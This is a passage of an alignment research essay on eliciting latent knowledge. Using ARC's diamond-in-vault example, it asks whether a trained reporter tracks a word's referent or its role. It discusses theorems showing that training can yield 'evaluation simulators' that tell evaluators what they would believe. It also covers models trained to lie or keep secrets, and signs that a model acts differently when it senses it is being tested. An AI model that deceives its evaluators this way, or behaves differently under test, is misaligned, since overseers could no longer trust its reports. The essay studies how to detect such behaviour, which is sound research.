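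The reassembled diamond doesn't fit this table. Once its atoms are back in place, it is the right material and does the right job, so it is a diamond on both readings. It is still unclear whether it is the *same* diamond. A reporter that compared only the two readings would say that there is a diamond in the vault, and the owner would have to ask about the stone's history to find out what had happened to it.

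The response to ARC's report already addresses the idea of stopping at unclear cases, and argues that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value. An example from the same debate supports this. Suppose a surgical AI turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would trouble nobody. Moving or rotating either is harmless, so the reporter can't tell from the geometry alone which changes should make it answer "ambiguous".

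The designers could add a special rule about mirror images only if they had thought of the problem. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have thought "Is the dog healthy?" was unambiguous, and might have found nothing wrong even after the dog died, since every organ would have looked normal.

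## Checking which reading a trained reporter has learned

After designers decide what the reporter should answer about the stone of X, they still have to check whether the reporter they trained gives that answer, and they cannot do so from its performance on the training scenes.

### Three reporters with the same record

In ordinary training scenes, the material that "diamond" refers to is also what fills the diamond role, and people can see whether a diamond is there. A reporter that follows the referent, one that follows the role, and a human simulator therefore all give the same answers.

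The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that labels are wrong 5% of the time, and someone wants to know whether they fit the referent reporter or the role reporter better. By Bayes' rule, each label changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(label, if labels follow the referent) / P(label, if labels follow the role)

In an ordinary scene, both probabilities are the same, so the odds are multiplied by 1. If the training procedure favoured the human simulator by ten to one at the start, perhaps because the simulator is simpler, the odds are still ten to one after ten thousand ordinary scenes.

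Now the trainers add one scene with X in the vault and label it "no". This shifts the odds towards the referent reporter by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Three such scenes shift them by a factor of 19³, or about 6,900, if the labelling errors are independent. If all three labels came from one labeller who misread the instructions, they count for little more than one.

The stone of X doesn't separate the role reporter from the human simulator, because both say yes. For that, the trainers need a theft that they staged themselves:

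| Scene and label | Probability of the label if it follows the referent | If it follows the role | If it follows the human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stone, "yes" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Stone of X, "no" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Staged theft behind a faked video, "no" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Real training doesn't compute these odds, but any method that uses only answers and labels will score the three reporters equally on ordinary scenes.

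The trainers have to choose a reading to label X, but not to label the theft. Judging by the Twin Earth experiments, labellers left to decide for themselves would fall far short of 95% agreement. A label on X also teaches the reporter a reading, so the trainers can no longer tell which one it would have learned without that label.

### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove that correct labels are not enough even when each question has one true answer. They use causal influence diagrams, networks in which arrows show what affects what. Some variables describe the environment, some are the AI's decisions, and one is the utility, the score the AI is trained to raise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI can see that variable when it decides. In the vault, the stone affects the video, the AI sees the video and gives an answer D, and an evaluator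 forms a verdict E. The score is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. The human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. An AI is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it gets the best achievable expected score in all of them.

An evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, in some training situation, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the AI can see. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. For example, if fakes with a certain glint regularly fool the labellers, a reporter gets a higher score by calling those fakes diamonds. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect.

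Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between AIs that are robustly capable on the training situations, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The strategy may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. This is because the same behaviour in training is best both for giving the most probable true answer and for matching the evaluator, although the best behaviours differ outside training. For example, an AI trained on an engineer's correct verdicts about code may learn to predict whether code works, or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

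Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, provided that the best policy differs between situations and that the AI's answer affects only the score. A reporter whose answers determine which plan goes ahead may not meet the last condition.

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training *may* go wrong, not how likely that is. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. The theorem does not apply to a strategy that favours honest AIs on some basis other than their answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback from the AI's internal states.

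### When the question has two true answers

Both theorems still assume that a question names exactly one shared variable. Suppose instead that nothing determines whether "diamond" names the variable for the material or the variable for the role. These two variables have the same value in every training scene.

The argument for Theorem 5.2 then seems to carry over, with "report the stuff" and "report the job" as the two goals. The same answers are best for both goals in training, but the best answers differ once X is in the vault. This time the evaluator need not be mistaken. Even if they knew every physical fact about every vault, their labels would fit both reporters until they had to label a stone of X.

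A capable reporter can learn shifts in labelling as well as mistakes. If labellers accept X at a jeweller's but reject it in a laboratory, the reporter will learn to do the same, although none of their labels is clearly wrong.

Friedl and colleagues do not prove any of this. They have a more general lemma about AIs that learn the wrong goal, but it compares the AI's goal with a training objective that is already fixed, and here the designers have not fixed one. A proof would also need a definition of honesty for a question that matches two variables.

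### Asking three questions about one stone

Designers can find out which reading a reporter follows without first choosing one themselves. They ask it three questions about the same scene:

1. Function: could the thing on the pedestal be set in a ring, where it would sparkle, and would it scratch steel?
2. Composition: does it consist of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a repeating lattice?
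3. Is it a diamond?

The questions about function and composition don't use the word "diamond" and have clear answers for X. The trainers can therefore label them, and even train the reporter on them, while leaving "Is it a diamond?" unlabelled wherever function and composition differ. They can then check whether the reporter's answer to "Is it a diamond?" follows function or composition.

In the illustrative scenes below, the camera shows a fine diamond unless stated otherwise. Each cell gives the answers on function, composition and "diamond", in that order.

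| What is in the vault | Referent reporter | Role reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original stone | yes, yes, **yes** | yes, yes, **yes** | yes, yes, **yes** |
| The stone of X | yes, no, **no** | yes, no, **yes** | yes, yes, **yes** |
| The original, ground to dust | no, yes, **yes** | no, yes, **no** | yes, yes, **yes** |
| Nothing | no, no, **no** | no, no, **no** | yes, yes, **yes** |
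| The original, but the camera shows an empty pedestal | yes, yes, **yes** | yes, yes, **yes** | no, no, **no** |

The trainers need both X and the dust. A reporter that says no to anything unusual matches the referent reporter on X but differs from it on the dust, since it says no to both. A reporter with a history-laden role also says no to both, because X has the wrong past and the dust can't fill the role. One that accepts whatever passes either test says yes to both. The human simulator gets the function and composition questions wrong, so the trainers can recognise it if they know what is in some of the vaults.

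To make the results easier to trust, the trainers should ask the questions in separate runs, so that the reporter can't adjust one answer to fit another. They should also vary the wording and the setting, since people's answers change with both. If the reporter applies "diamond" by composition in laboratory scenes and by function in market scenes, it has no single reading. By asking a separate question for each clause of the role, the trainers could change one property at a time and see which change turns a yes into a no.

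### How a reporter that models people could pass

A reporter might answer all three questions by predicting what its trainers would say. Trainers who put X in the vault themselves know that it contains no carbon and scratches steel, so the reporter would answer both of those questions correctly. It would also give the trainers' answer on "diamond", which would make it look exactly like a referent reporter or a role reporter, depending on who the trainers are.

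Later, a thief leaves a fake diamond in a vault that nobody staged. The trainers would have only the video, so the reporter gives the answers they would draw from it. Theorem 5.2 describes this situation. Adding test scenes covers more situations in which the evaluator is right, but can't cover any in which the evaluator would be wrong. The three questions can therefore expose a bad reporter, but a reporter that passes them may still be bad.

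*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use this tendency to model evaluators. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator, and the trained model must then answer for a better evaluator than any it has seen. In an arithmetic task where the rewards favoured agreeing with the user, this cut the rate at which models accepted wrong sums from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine runs failed to learn it. Trainers at the vault could mark some answers "judged from the video" and others "judged after laboratory tests". But an evaluator with perfect information would still need a reading of "diamond", and the experiments, on political bias and arithmetic, do not test this.

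### What an internal state represents

The remaining option is to look inside the model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing them or having them as goals. Finding that a concept of diamond is active is not enough, because it would be active whether the model represented a diamond in the vault or no diamond there.

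According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents appeal to *information*, *use* or both. Information concerns what the state correlates with under relevant conditions, such as those of training, and use concerns what the state causes. Researchers often measure information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. A probe for "diamond" trained on ordinary scenes would correlate equally well with the carbon lattice and with the job.

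Looking at how a network uses its internal states might do better. Chalmers describes an experiment on a network that played the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activity representing a black tile to the activity representing a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Someone could switch on whatever a probe identifies as "diamond" in the vault's predictor and see whether the predictor forecasts scratched steel or a positive test for carbon. It may well forecast both, since they always went together in training. Chalmers accepts that use often leaves several interpretations open. He also notes that training a probe requires knowing the true answers, which is easy for a board game and much harder in realistic cases.

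*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) applies Putnam's Twin Earth argument to systems that deal only in language, arguing that if language models can refer at all, two physically identical ones could use "water" for different liquids. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) likewise argues that the history of a word's use can largely determine what it refers to. If so, a complete scan of a network would not reveal what its word "diamond" refers to.

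Chalmers suggests that interpreters can take facts about the environment into account, or restrict themselves to content that depends only on the system's internal state. He adds that they can often replace a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

The difficulty seems less serious for the reporter than for interpretability in general. The designers already know that the usual stones are C. They need to know whether the reporter's rule is to check if a new stone is the same stuff as the usual ones or to check what the stone can do. Identical reporters on Earth and Twin Earth would use the same rule, so the designers could find it inside the network even if they could not find the referent there. The description has to be precise, though, because "the hard, clear stuff around here" would also fit a stone of X in the vault.

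### Tools that describe activations in words

In an early benchmark, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, where the models answered correctly, so the labels fitted both "the correct answer" and "what the model will output". On harder questions with Bob, where the two differ, the best probing method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The vault needs a test of the same form, but role and referent both give a true answer about X, whereas one of the two candidates in Bob's prompts was false.

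Newer tools answer questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Such an oracle closely resembles ARC's reporter. The training set had about a million examples: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and passages in which the oracle had to predict the words just before or after an activation.

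Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. The oracles identified 59% of hidden instructions, against 52% for the best earlier tool that reads internal states, and 21% of hidden words, against 4%. They matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of four tasks. They did less well at recovering facts about fictional people that a model had learned in fine-tuning, getting about 14% right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express doubt.

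No task in that paper separates role from referent. Designers also couldn't find out which reading the reporter has learned by asking an oracle whether the predictor thinks there is a diamond, because the oracle learned the word from ordinary text too and has its own reading of it. Questions about carbon and scratched steel are safer because they avoid the word.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports results at or near chance on three tasks where an oracle could not succeed by guessing the nearby text and paraphrasing it. Oracles also sometimes answered from their own knowledge without using the activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the poor performance on yes-or-no tasks to a bias towards answering "No". In a test for reasoning distorted to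 please the user, the original oracle answered correctly only half the time, but it leaned more strongly towards "Yes" for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time.

This habit matters for the vault because an oracle that says no to everything would look like a referent reporter on X. Trainers should compare the strength of its answers, including its answer about the dust.

Bauer and colleagues also built a better oracle, raising its chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, but its answers still frequently include made-up details. Drawing ten answers per item and keeping only the items on which at least eight agreed raised accuracy on a hidden-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded about four-fifths of the items. An oracle's failure to mention a concept also isn't good evidence that the predictor doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to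 Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle might never mention carbon even when the predictor represents it.

*Natural language autoencoders* don't need labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They could also steer the original model by editing a description and turning it back into an activation. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, the poem followed the edit about half the time.

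Researchers could use the same technique to test a reporter on the three questions from the inside. With X in the vault, they could change only "contains no carbon" to "contains carbon" in the description and see whether the reporter's answer about the diamond changes from no to yes. If the answer instead changes from yes to no when "scratches steel" becomes "crumbles", the reporter follows the role.

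The main obstacle is that the descriptions are less reliable about details, such as the difference between C and X, than about themes. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested awareness of being tested more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, even when the model wrote nothing about it. A reporter with similar awareness could behave differently in staged vaults.

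Two papers from September 2026 address invented details. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about that text. People can inspect the text, but the answer would depend on how the separate model reads "diamond". *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) checks the claims in a description against the source. This can expose an invented chronicle, but not a mistake about which reading the model uses.

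*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) reports the closest test of how language models understand kinds. It tested whether models distinguish what is true of a kind in principle, such as tigers having stripes, from what is merely common, such as cars having radios. When the comparison controlled for how common each property was, models before GPT-4 struggled and GPT-4 succeeded. This does not test role against referent, because being hard and being made of carbon may both be true of diamond in principle.

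Nobody appears to have tried any of these tools on a case where the thing that fills a word's role is not its referent. In a small first experiment, researchers could fine-tune a language model on stories about a mineral with an invented name, whose composition and uses always occur together, and then ask the three questions about stories in which one occurs without the other. The invented name matters because current models' training data includes a great deal about diamonds and Twin Earth. Compute should not be an obstacle, since Karvonen and colleagues needed only ten GPU-hours to train an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters.
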